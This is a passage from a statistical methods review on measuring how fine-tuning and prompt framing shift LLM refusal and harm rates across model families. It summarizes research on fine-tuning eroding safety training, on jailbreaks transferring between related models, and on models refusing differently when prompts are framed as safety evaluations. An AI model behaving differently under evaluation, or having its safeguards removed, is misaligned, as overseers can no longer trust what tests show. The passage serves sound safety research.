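Omitting the varying slopes can also hide an effect. In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) studied how accuracy in different languages depends on how many tokens a model needs per word. Across seven models, the average effect on reasoning tasks was indistinguishable from zero, but the effects in individual models were typically about 6 points above or below that average.

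### Partial pooling

A mixed-effects regression also adjusts the estimate for each model. An analyst could take each model's measured shift at face value, or give every model the overall average. Partial pooling is a compromise between these:

$$\hat d_m=\hat\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\text{SE}_m^2}\,(d_m-\hat\mu)$$

In Kaya's data, the differences between models are much larger than the noise, so partial pooling hardly changes the estimates. Llama's goes from −10.3 to −9.8 points, and Qwen3-4B's from +3.8 to +3.4. With only 50 prompts and the same shift and tau, Llama's estimate would have moved to −7.4. Partial pooling therefore corrects extreme results most when they come from small tests, where extremes are often due to chance.

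The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model answered 47% of the coding questions and 84% of the reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate is about 66%, midway between the two groups. Pooling would similarly skew a comparison of interventions if one model contributed many more replies than the others.

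Luettgau and colleagues found that on most tasks in an agent benchmark, models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A bell curve fits such data poorly, so they used a beta-binomial regression, which gives each task its own success rate. Refusal data can look similar, since models always refuse many prompts and always answer many others.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, compared four ways of estimating uncertainty.

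That paper reports that methods that ignored the grouping in the data could produce spurious differences between models. When the amount of data changed, its estimates of the effect of reasoning effort changed a quarter as much with the hierarchical method as with resampling whole groups of questions.

Luettgau and colleagues advise treating two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely inside the interval for the other, but this rule is unreliable. A poorly tested model has a wide interval, which can easily contain a narrow one even when the models differ. Checking the interval for the difference between the models against a preset margin, as Kaya did for single shifts, avoids this mistake.

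### Related models count for less

Prediction intervals and partial pooling, in their simplest forms, treat the tested models as independent draws from a wider group, which related models are not. If $n$ models come in families of $k$, and the effects in two models from one family have correlation $r$, the effective number of models is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)r},\qquad r=\frac{\tau_F^2}{\tau_F^2+\tau_M^2}$$

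Twelve models, three from each of four families, count as six independent models if $r$ is 0.5, twelve if $r$ is 0, and four if $r$ is 1. If $r$ is 0.5, adding more models from the same four families cannot raise the effective number above eight. Testing a new family is therefore usually more informative than testing another size of Llama.

Estimating $r$ requires several models from each of several families, and few experiments include them. Cao and colleagues' Alpaca fine-tunes allow a rough comparison of variation within one family and between families, because four of their eight models are Qwen3 models. The rise in harm rate had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across those four and 14.6 points across the averages for the five families, so on this dataset the four Qwen3 models add little more information than one would. The average rise is 24.8 points if models are weighted equally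 and 28.3 points if families are.

However, all four Qwen3 models belong to one generation, and the other families contributed one model each, so we can't tell how much models within those other families vary. The two Gemma models that Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned in English responded very differently from each other, so a value of $r$ from one family and one intervention may not apply to others.

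There is more evidence on whether related models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for those with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies.

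Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the formula for the effective number to nine models from seven families that were judging how pairs of sentences relate. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as $9/(1+8\times0.39)$, or about 2.2, independent models. Models from the same family had a pairwise correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the average for other pairs, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different families. Keeping one model per family didn't help. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike in their errors on rough numerical estimates.

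These results make it risky to assume that models from different companies are independent. But they don't give a value of $r$ for refusal, because two models can make the same mistakes and still respond differently to fine-tuning.

Shared pretraining seems to matter more than a shared name. Chang and colleagues found that models from the same pretraining run are more alike in which jailbreaks work on them, and that changing the safety-training data hardly changed this extra similarity, even though it roughly halved the average rate of non-refusal. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a related 2025 finding by Tan and colleagues that attacks optimized on a pretrained model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than attacks optimized on unrelated models.

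An analyst should therefore group models by ancestry where it is known. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from Llama's weights, so it is not independent of the Llama models. Linguists face the same difficulty with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that a random effect for each language family captures only part of the dependence, because it ignores the branches within the family, and uses a family tree instead. A tree would fit language models less well, since a model can inherit its weights from one ancestor and be trained on another's answers.

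### Fixed or random models

Whether to treat models as fixed or random depends on the claim. A company choosing between three models cares only about those three, so it should treat them as fixed and estimate a separate effect for each. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually pick them deliberately and rarely want to generalize to a population of models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also treats models as fixed, with random effects for questions and groups of related questions.

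A claim about Llama and Qwen in general covers models in those families that nobody tested, so it requires a fixed effect for family and a random effect for models within each family. A claim about how much model families differ in general requires a random effect for family too.

Burnat and Davidson (2026) provide an example with fixed models in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*. They tested whether five chat models from four families refuse more often when the prompt describes the request as part of a safety evaluation than when it describes a live conversation. Each model gave 840 replies, but to only 20 underlying requests. Burnat and Davidson judged 20 requests too few to estimate random effects reliably, so in their main regression they instead adjusted the standard errors for repeated use of the same requests. That adjustment matters because a single request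 produced 29 of OLMo-3-7B's 48 harmful replies.

The evaluation wording raised refusal by 4.3 points in OLMo-3-7B, which was not significant on its own, and lowered it by 19.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.1 points in Llama-3.1-70B. All four of the other models differed significantly from OLMo. But only the Llama family contributed more than one of the five models, and the effects in its two models differ by 12.5 points, more than the effect in Llama-3.1-8B differs from that in either the Mistral or the Phi model. OLMo's unusual result could therefore be specific to that model rather than typical of its family. The result also depends partly on the judge. With Llama Guard, the number of models that differed significantly from OLMo in their rate of harmful replies fell from three to one.

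Random effects can also be hard to estimate when there are few models. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, reports that letting effects vary by model produced singular fits, which usually means that the software estimated some variance as zero or some correlation as perfect. Its main analysis therefore gives each model its own baseline but assumes the same effects for all of them. This compromise is common, but it rules out the variation that a study of heterogeneity is meant to measure. A variance estimate of zero from a handful of models is weak evidence that they all respond alike.

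Bayesian methods avoid estimates of exactly zero by combining the data with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. With few models, the prior can largely determine the estimate. Luettgau and colleagues gave the standard deviation between models a half-normal prior (the right half of a bell curve centred on zero), with a scale of 0.1 log-odds in one example and 0.5 in another. At a compliance rate of 40%, these scales correspond to about 2.4 and 12 percentage points.

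With Kaya's three shifts, the narrower prior gives a median tau of about 4 points and the wider one about 8. Luettgau and colleagues chose their priors for differences in accuracy, so neither may suit shifts in refusal. They recommend simulating data from the prior to see whether the results look reasonable. Even with seven models, Uppadhyay and colleagues found that their prior pulled the individual slopes strongly towards the average.

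NIST, the US standards agency, compared mixed-effects regressions with simpler averages on real and simulated benchmarks. Both methods gave similar estimates of accuracy, and well-specified regressions estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. The regressions also rely on more assumptions, some of which the analyst can check. For a comparison of families, the most useful check is to repeat the analysis with a narrower and a wider prior for $\tau_F$. If the conclusion changes, the study needs more families.

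## Finding which prompts respond and what makes models differ

Few developers release suitable models, so adding families to a study is harder than adding prompts. An experiment with four families can easily include a thousand prompts, and every model can answer each one with and without the intervention. That is enough data to learn which kinds of prompt the intervention affects most, and to check whether one model shifts further than another only because more of the prompts are borderline for it.

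Causal machine learning methods estimate the CATE from many features at once. A prompt's features might include its risk category, its length, the starting model's refusal rate on it, and an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). These methods need many units because they search through many ways of dividing the units by their features.

A search across only a few model families can't distinguish between competing explanations. Among the eight models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on maths problems, only OLMo-2-13B became much less safe. Every feature that OLMo-2-13B has and the other seven lack explains that result equally well.

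### Methods for units with one observed outcome

Most of these methods come from statistics for medicine and social science, where each person either receives the treatment or doesn't. The analyst supplies each unit's features, its treatment and its outcome, and gets back an estimated effect for any combination of features. Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, compare three meta-learners, which are recipes for turning an ordinary prediction method into an estimator of effects:

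- The S-learner fits a single model that predicts the outcome from the features and the treatment together. The estimated effect is the model's prediction with the treatment minus its prediction without. Since the treatment is just one more input, the model may ignore it, which biases the estimates towards zero.
- The T-learner fits one model to the treated units and another to the untreated ones, then subtracts their predictions. The two models make different errors, and subtraction can turn those errors into an apparent variation in the effect.
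- The X-learner starts with the same two models. For each treated unit, it subtracts the predicted untreated outcome from the observed one, and for each untreated unit it does the reverse. It then fits the resulting estimates of individual effects to the features, separately in each group, and takes a weighted average of the two fits. Poor predictions in the first step carry over into the second.

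An example from Künzel and colleagues shows how the T-learner fails. The treatment raises everyone's outcome by exactly 1, but there are only ten treated units and many untreated ones. A cautious analyst fits a straight line to the treated units and a more detailed curve with two jumps to the untreated ones. The estimated effect is the difference between the two fits, so it also has two jumps, even though the true effect is constant. In their simulations, no meta-learner was best in every case, but the X-learner was never the worst.

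Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, propose the R-learner, which has two steps. The first predicts each unit's outcome from its features alone, $\hat m(X_i)$, and its probability of receiving the treatment, $\hat e(X_i)$, using models that did not train on that unit. The second finds the effect function $\tau$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i\Big[\big(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\big)-\big(W_i-\hat e(X_i)\big)\,\tau(X_i)\Big]^2$$

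usually with a penalty for complexity, where $W_i$ is 1 for treated units and 0 for the others. Subtracting the two predictions removes differences between the groups that existed before the treatment. Nie and Wager illustrate the problem with a study of phone calls that urged people to vote. A naive comparison suggests that a call raised turnout by 4 percentage points, but a proper analysis puts any effect below 1 point. The R-learner still fails if something outside the recorded features influenced both who got a call and who voted.

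*Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) presents causal forests, which estimate effects within groups of similar units. A causal tree repeatedly splits the units by their features, for example into short and long prompts, choosing splits that make the estimated effects in the resulting groups as different as possible. In each final group, the estimated effect is the average outcome of the treated units minus that of the untreated units. The forest averages the estimates from many such trees, each grown on a random subsample, and provides a confidence interval.

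Using the same data to choose a tree's groups and measure their effects would exaggerate the differences between groups. Wager and Athey therefore require "honest" trees. Their main version uses half of each tree's subsample to choose the groups and the other half to estimate the effects. The halves are drawn again for each tree, so every unit contributes to both tasks across the forest.

The confidence intervals are reliable only in large samples with few features, and only if outcomes change smoothly with those features. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* that without strong assumptions, no method can reliably recover the whole effect function if the number of features grows as fast as the logarithm of the number of units. For SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts, that logarithm is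 about 6, while an embedding typically has hundreds of features. The result concerns very large samples, so 6 isn't a strict limit, but the gap is a good reason to start with a handful of features.

### What running both conditions makes unnecessary

Many of these methods exist because analysts see only one outcome per person. Wager and Athey say this is why they can't train a model directly on individual effects, and Künzel and colleagues note that if they could observe those effects, they could regress them on the features. An experimenter who runs every prompt under both conditions can observe each prompt's effect and run that regression.

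For each prompt, the experimenter subtracts the refusal rate before the intervention from the rate after it. Any prediction method can then learn how that change, $d$, depends on the features. The experimenter no longer needs the X-learner's estimated individual effects or a model of which prompts received the treatment.

The R-learner reduces to the same regression. Every prompt appears once in each condition, so its treatment probability is ½. If the predicted outcome is the prompt's own average over the two conditions, both of its terms in the R-learner's loss equal $\frac14(d-\tau)^2$, and minimizing the loss is the same as fitting $\tau$ to the observed changes $d$ by least squares. An ordinary random forest trained on $d$ can also replace a causal forest. The full R-learner and causal forest remain useful for usage logs.

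Pairing also makes it easier to choose between prediction methods. *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) recommends simulations for choosing a meta-learner, because real data don't reveal the true effects. With paired prompts, the experimenter can set some prompts aside, predict their changes and see which method comes closest.

The observed changes are still noisy, because with one reply per condition $d$ can only be −1, 0 or 1, whatever the true change in the probability of refusal. Discovery and measurement therefore still need separate data.

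### Why the largest changes are mostly noise

Suppose a model refuses each of 400 prompts half the time, and an intervention does not change that rate. A researcher draws five replies to each prompt before the intervention and five after. By chance, about 22 prompts will have at least three fewer refusals after the intervention. The refusal rate on those 22 will fall by an average of 64 percentage points, and the researcher may well find something they have in common. If the researcher draws new replies in both conditions, the average change on these prompts will be close to zero.

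Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, describe the same problem, the winner's curse, in tuning instructions for language models. The instruction that scores highest on a set of test questions probably owes some of its score to luck on those questions. To correct for this, they repeatedly split an evaluation set, using one part to weight the candidate instructions and the other to score them.

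New replies to the selected prompts show only whether those prompts respond. Testing a general claim about them, such as that fictional framing makes a prompt more sensitive, requires new prompts of the same kind.

### Sorting prompts by predicted effect

Chernozhukov and colleagues combine discovery and measurement in a procedure that works with any prediction method. Instead of trying to estimate the effect on every kind of unit, it estimates the average effect in a few groups. With paired prompts, the steps are:

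1. Divide the prompts at random into two halves.
2. Train a model on the first half to predict each prompt's change from its features.
3. Without changing that model, use it to predict the changes in the second half, and sort those prompts into groups from the smallest predicted effect to the largest.
4. Average the observed changes in each group. These are the sorted-group effects.
5. Compare the features of the most and least affected groups.
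6. Repeat with many random splits and report the median results.

The last step prevents a researcher from picking a convenient split, whether deliberately or not. However, combining many 95% intervals by taking the medians of their endpoints guarantees only a 90% interval.

Step 4 has to use the observed changes because the predicted ones can be badly wrong. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated 1,000 units on which the treatment had no effect. A random forest trained on half of them still predicted sizeable effects for some groups. Estimates from the observed outcomes in the other half were much closer to zero.

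A line fitted to the observed changes in the second half, with the predicted change as the input, summarizes how well the predictions match. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right scale. A slope near 0 means either that the effect doesn't vary or that the model failed to predict how it varies, so the procedure can miss real variation if the features are poor. The group with the largest predicted effect also may not have the largest actual effect, which *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) explicitly allows for.

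Small groups make the estimates imprecise. If 400 prompts leave 200 for measurement, sorting those into five groups puts 40 in each. With the per-prompt variance from Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B test, the difference between the top and bottom groups has a standard error of 8.9 points. A single split would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference only if it were at least about 25 points. With two groups of 100, the threshold falls to about 16 points, so a typical safety benchmark is large enough for two or three groups at most.

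Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues apply the same principle to free text in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026). They group prompts by topic, show a language model 20 pairs of replies from before and after an intervention, and ask it to describe a difference. A second model then uses the description to judge whether each reply to a held-out prompt came from before or after the intervention. They use all replies to a given prompt either for discovery or for testing, because otherwise near-copies of the discovery data could leak into the test.

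On prompts about personality and values, the held-out test confirmed an average of 108 of 135 descriptions for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces, but none of 135 for a version of Llama-2-7B trained to forget Harry Potter. A search can find only the changes that its prompts bring out, and the second intervention's side effects appeared on a different collection. On prompts that asked the models to complete text about named subjects, the test confirmed about 10 of 50 descriptions for the Llama-2 version.

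### Composition and response

One model can shift more than another because it has more borderline prompts or because the intervention has a larger effect on prompts with the same starting refusal rate. Call the first difference composition and the second response. Suppose an experimenter divides each model's prompts into firm ones, which it almost always refuses, and borderline ones:

| | Model A: share of prompts | Model A: change in refusal | Model B: share of prompts | Model B: change in refusal |
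|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 80% | −1 point | 50% | −1 point |
| Borderline | 20% | −20 points | 50% | −30 points |
| **All prompts** | 100% | **−4.8 points** | 100% | **−15.5 points** |

The gap between the two averages is −10.7 points. If $s$ is the share of prompts in group $g$ and $e$ is the effect there, the gap splits exactly into two sums:

$$\Delta_B-\Delta_A=\underbrace{\sum_g (s_{Bg}-s_{Ag})\,e_{Ag}}_{\text{composition}}+\underbrace{\sum_g s_{Bg}\,(e_{Bg}-e_{Ag})}_{\text{response}}$$

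To find the composition part, we give Model A the same mix of prompts as Model B but keep Model A's own effects. Its average shift becomes $0.5\times(-1)+0.5\times(-20)=-10.5$, which is 5.7 points lower than before. The remaining 5.0 points come from response, because the effect on borderline prompts is 10 points larger in Model B and half of Model B's prompts are borderline. Economists use the same arithmetic, called Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps.

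The split depends on the order of the steps. Changing the effects first and the mix second gives −2.0 points for response and −8.7 for composition. Each part differs by 3 points between the two orders because Model B has both more borderline prompts and a larger effect on them, and the interaction between these two differences goes to whichever part comes second. An experimenter can report both orders, or report −5.7 for composition alone, −2.0 for response alone and −3.0 for the interaction.

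The decomposition can also test whether temperature acts only through the refusal margin. If it does, it has the same effect on any two prompts with the same margin, so the whole gap between two models should come from composition. A sizeable response part would suggest another cause, such as different sampling cut-offs. Fine-tuning need not affect prompts with the same margin equally, so either part could be large.

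### Measuring the starting rate twice

Sorting prompts by their starting refusal rate creates a false effect if the experimenter uses the same replies to sort the prompts and to calculate the shift. Suppose a model refuses every prompt 80% of the time and the intervention does nothing. With five replies per prompt, about a third of the prompts get five refusals, a measured refusal rate of 100%. When the experimenter samples new replies after the intervention, the model refuses those prompts about 80% of the time, so their rate appears to fall by 20 points. The rate for the other prompts appears to rise by about 10 points.

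This is regression to the mean, and a second set of baseline replies prevents it. The first set assigns each prompt to a group, and the second measures the refusal rate before the intervention. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) avoids the same bias by choosing its starting instruction in advance. Starting from the best-scoring instruction would have made later gains look too small.

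A second baseline doesn't correct the sorting errors. Some borderline prompts will still be sorted into the firm group, probably more in the model that has more borderline prompts. Drawing more replies for the first set reduces these errors.

Wide groups cause a different error. Suppose "borderline" covers starting refusal rates from 50% to 90%, and all of Model A's borderline prompts are at 90% while all of Model B's are at 50%. A fine-tune that lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1 on every prompt reduces refusal by 13 points in Model A's group and 23 points in Model B's. The 10-point gap would count as a difference in response, although it comes entirely from the starting rates. Narrower groups reduce this error, as does modelling the change as a smooth function of the starting log-odds. If one model has no prompts in some range, we can't tell from the data how it would respond there.

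### Properties that predict an effect and properties that cause it

A prompt feature can reliably predict sensitivity to an intervention without causing that sensitivity. For example, most copyright requests were unstable in Larsen's temperature experiment. Something about copyright may make replies unstable, or copyright requests may tend to have refusal margins near zero, where any prompt would be unstable. Either way, the topic is a moderator and helps in choosing which prompts to retest. Changing the topic while keeping the margin fixed would make the replies more stable only if the first explanation is correct.

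An experimenter can test this by rewriting prompts, but a rewrite rarely changes just one thing. *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that any edit to a prompt combines the intended change with a particular wording. One solution it discusses is to make the same change in several ways and check that the effect is stable. For example, an experimenter who suspects that fictional framing makes prompts sensitive to the intervention could write five different fictional framings for each request.

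Models are harder to rewrite than prompts because the developer chooses a model's pretraining data, size, architecture and safety training, and each of these influences the intervention's effect on refusal. Statisticians call the developer a common cause of these four factors.

Model size can predict an intervention's effect without influencing it, because a developer that releases larger models may also use more thorough safety training. Including safety training in a regression would remove this false association, but only if the analyst could measure the training well, and developers publish few details about it. Four families also allow only three independent comparisons, so a regression can't separate the influence of four properties that differ only from family to family.

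Comparing sizes within a family keeps the developer fixed but not always the training, as with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

Frauen and colleagues call an effect identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together determine a single answer. The effect of safety training isn't identifiable from a comparison of released model families, no matter how many prompts the models answer.

### Experiments that can identify a cause

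The most direct test is to retrain one model with a single property changed. An experimenter could take one pretrained model, give some copies one kind of safety training and the rest another, and then fine-tune all of them on the same maths problems. If the harm rate rises by 12 points in the first set and 4 in the second, the choice of safety training accounts for the 8-point difference. Each kind of training needs several random seeds.

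Safety training may reduce sensitivity through composition, by leaving fewer borderline prompts, or through response, by making refusal harder to change at the same starting rate. A regression that controls for the starting refusal rate would hide the composition effect, because safety training affects that rate.

Outsiders can repeat safety training, but repeating the pretraining of a large model is usually too expensive. Frauen and colleagues note that even developers often rely on small-scale experiments to choose their pretraining data. A cause found in a model with a billion weights may not matter in one with 30 billion.

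A second kind of experiment changes the model's internal activations while it runs. Cao and colleagues measured a loss of separation between harmful and harmless requests at the last token before the reply, and this kind of experiment could test whether that loss causes the drop in refusal. An experimenter would restore the original separation at that token in the fine-tuned model and see whether refusals return. The experimenter should also apply a random change of the same size to other copies of the model, in case any disturbance makes refusals return.

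The experimenter should restore only the separation between harmful and harmless requests. Copying all of the starting model's activations at that token would bring back its first word almost by construction, so it would prove little. If restoring the separation in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B removed most of the difference between their shifts, that would be good evidence that the difference comes from changes in the separation. It still wouldn't explain why fine-tuning erodes the separation more in one model, which depends on how the developers trained them.

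### Carrying a result to a new model

Experimenters can use group effects to forecast the shift in a model that nobody has fine-tuned yet. They measure only the new model's starting refusal rates, then multiply its share of prompts in each group by the effect found for that group in an earlier model and add the results. If 30% of the new model's prompts are borderline and the rest are firm, the forecast shift is −6.7 points using Model A's effects and −9.7 points using Model B's.

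This forecast requires several assumptions:

- Prompts in the same group respond alike in the old and new models. Models A and B already violate this, since their borderline prompts fell by 20 and 30 points, so the forecast should be a range.
- The new model resembles the tested ones in whatever else affects the response. Results from models that answer immediately may not apply to one that reasons first.
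- The intervention, the prompts and the judge's error rates are effectively the same.

An experimenter can test the forecast by leaving out each family in turn, predicting its shifts from the other families, and comparing the predictions with the measured shifts. The average shift of the other families is a good benchmark. If the group effects don't predict the omitted family's shifts better than that average does, the starting refusal rates add nothing useful to the forecast.

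## Which model properties predict sensitivity

Researchers have tried to predict a model's sensitivity from its starting refusal rate, safety training, size, internal activations and general quality. Any of these could help predict an intervention's effect without causing that effect.

The evidence for each property gets one of three grades. "Varied by experiment" means experimenters changed the property in copies of the same model. "Seen across many models" means the property correlated with sensitivity across at least ten models from several families. "Seen in a handful" covers smaller studies.

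### The starting refusal rate

A model's starting refusal rate could predict its sensitivity because it partly reflects how many prompts are borderline for that model. This is hard to test because the shift is measured from that same starting rate. Regression to the mean therefore affects models as it does prompts, and models with high measured starting rates will tend to show falls even if the intervention did nothing.

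Suppose the true shift is unrelated to the true starting rate. If $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of the true starting rates across models and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the measurement errors, a regression of the measured shifts on the measured starting rates has the slope

$$-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

For example, if the true starting rates have a standard deviation of 4 points and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the slope is −9/25, or −0.36. A model measured at 10 points above average will appear to fall 3.6 points further than average. If the true shift is the same in every model and the later measurement is equally noisy, noise alone produces a correlation of −0.42 between starting rate and shift.

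Only errors that differ between the two measurements have this effect, so using the same prompts before and after the intervention reduces it. Random variation in sampled replies remains, and greedy decoding doesn't eliminate label flips on borderline prompts.

Using one baseline run as the predictor and a second to calculate the shift again removes the bias. Noise in the predictor still shrinks any real slope, multiplying it by $\sigma_x^2/(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_e^2)$, or 0.64 in the example. Dividing the measured slope by that factor corrects the shrinkage.

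In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and scored how well aligned their replies were from 0 to 10. Models with higher starting scores lost more points (r = −0.60), but this correlation may be an artifact of subtracting the starting score to calculate the loss. The starting score didn't predict the difference between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code (r = −0.15), which doesn't involve that subtraction.

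Noise is probably not the main explanation. Each score averages 720 replies, which suggests a standard error of about 0.1 points. Even if the true starting scores had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, noise would produce a false slope of only −0.04. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that well-aligned models may lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, and a low starting score also leaves less room for a drop.

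A model's initial tendency to refuse does not clearly predict its sensitivity in Cao and colleagues' eight Alpaca fine-tunes. The correlation between a model's starting harm rate and the rise in that rate after fine-tuning is 0.42, but it becomes −0.47 without Ministral-8B, the only model that started above 10%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both started at 0.7%, yet their harm rates rose by 46.2 and 18.6 percentage points, respectively.

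Refusal margins should predict sensitivity better than a refusal rate near 0% or 100%, because they can separate firm refusals from weak ones. Kaya cites a 2026 finding by Razan and Shivam that 4-bit rounding breaks a model's weakest refusals. That result helps predict which of a model's responses will change, but it doesn't establish that average margins explain differences between models.

### The amount of safety training

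More safety training might push refusal margins further from zero, so a later fine-tune would have more to undo. Outsiders can test this by giving copies of one model different amounts of safety training.

*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to train copies of Llama-2-7B, a pretrained model with no safety training, on 22,500 to 65,600 examples of human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. Each copy was then fine-tuned on GSM8K, a dataset of maths problems. Before the maths training, every copy gave harmful answers to at most 1 of 100 test requests. Afterwards, the harm rate was 33% in the copy trained on the fewest preference examples and 15% in the copy trained on the most.

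The size of this effect is uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent figures. One table lists the first copy's harm rate as 53% instead of 33%, and another lists 47% and 11% for the two copies. In every version, the copy with more examples did much better.

In Mistral-7B, by contrast, the harm rate after maths training was 12% with 22,500 safety examples and 22% with 65,600. This difference could be chance, because it has a standard error of about 5 points from the 100 prompts alone and each figure seems to come from a single fine-tune. After Alpaca training, the larger safety set lowered the harm rate in both models, from 69% to 32% in Llama and from 80% to 69% in Mistral.

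The larger set also raised Llama's helpfulness before fine-tuning, from 1.36 on a five-point scale with 22,500 examples to 2.08 with 65,600. The preference data covers helpfulness as well as harm, so we can't attribute the whole effect to extra training on refusals.

Perin and colleagues also strengthened the effect of safety training directly. They subtracted the pretrained weights from the safety-trained ones, kept only the few largest directions of the difference, and added them to the model again:

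$$W_{\text{new}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W+\alpha\,P(\Delta W)$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change from safety training, $P$ keeps its largest directions and $\alpha$ sets how much to add. At $\alpha=1.25$, the harm rate of the Llama copy with 65,600 examples was 7% instead of 52% after training on Dolly, and 9% instead of 32% after Alpaca. The corresponding Mistral copy hardly benefited on Alpaca, with a harm rate of 66% instead of 69%, although Perin and colleagues used a smaller $\alpha$ there because larger values produced nonsense. The method also lowered Llama's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79, so its harm rate may have fallen partly because the model became less capable or more abrupt.

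Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave chat models additional safety training. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on either 256 or 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Both versions then had a harm rate of 0% on HEx-PHI, compared with about 6% to 7% for the originals. The table shows harm rates after training all the weights on 100 harmless examples, averaged over two seeds.

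| Model and later data | No extra safety training | 256 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

In all four rows, the copy with 10,000 safety examples ended up safer than the copy with 256. The gap is largest for Llama on Alpaca, at 26 points, and the other three are between 5 and 12 points. A second set of Alpaca results for Llama, on randomly chosen examples, shows a gap of about 20 points.

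In every row, the copies given 256 examples of extra safety training did worse than those given none, possibly because a short extra round disturbs the developer's original safety training without fully replacing it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The extra training looked even less useful with LoRA. After 100 Alpaca examples, Llama's harm rate was 2.4% with no extra safety training, 24.5% with 256 safety examples and 11.0% with 10,000.

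The starting harm rate was also a limited predictor in these results. Two copies of Llama that both started with a measured harm rate of 0% ended up 26 points apart.

Another experiment separates a model's final safety from its sensitivity. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Llama-2-7B the same general instruction training but different numbers of safety examples, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. The two smaller safety sets in the table are random samples from the largest.

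| Safety examples | Harm rate before Alpaca | Harm rate after | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.7% | 56.3% | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 41.3% | 34.7 | 2.3 |
| 7,700 | 3.3% | 32.3% | 29.0 | 2.6 |

The copy with the most safety data was the safest after fine-tuning, mainly because it was the safest before. Unsafe behavior rose by a similar number of percentage points in every copy, and in log-odds it rose most in the copy with the most safety data. So more safety training seems to make a model safer, but this experiment is little evidence that it makes the model less sensitive to fine-tuning.

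### Similarity between the safety data and later data

Safety training may be easier to undo if its examples resemble the later fine-tuning data. The two sets would then activate similar parts of the model, and fine-tuning would make larger changes to the weights that support refusal.

Hsiung and colleagues tested this by choosing the safety examples most or least similar to each dataset used in later training. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between activations at the last token of each example. Two of the four later datasets, Alpaca and SAMSum (conversations with summaries), were harmless. The third contained list-writing tasks chosen for their similarity to each other, and the fourth contained 100 harmful requests with harmful answers.

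In Llama-2-7B, the copies trained on similar and dissimilar safety data started with nearly equal harm rates. After fine-tuning without added defences, the copy with similar safety data had the higher harm rate in seven of eight comparisons. The average difference was only about 2.6 points, and the largest was 7.3. The exception was fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, after which the harm rate of the copy with similar safety data was 2.7 points lower.

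The paper's main result is a gap of up to 10.33 points in harm rate between models given similar and dissimilar safety data. For example, after training on SAMSum, Llama-2-13B had a harm rate of 80.3% with similar safety data and 70.0% with dissimilar data. But with the same number of safety examples, the similar-data copies of this model were already less safe before fine-tuning, at 16.7% compared with 10.3% on average. After subtracting the starting rates and averaging over the four datasets, the harm rate rose about 1 point less with similar data than with dissimilar data when there were 5,000 safety examples, and about 3 points more when there were 1,000.

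The experiment on similarity as a predictor is well designed because it varied similarity while holding the amount of safety data fixed. However, the effect on sensitivity looks small, and distinguishing it from noise would require repeating the training with different seeds. Similarity is also hard to use as a predictor for released models because most developers don't publish their safety data.

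### Size

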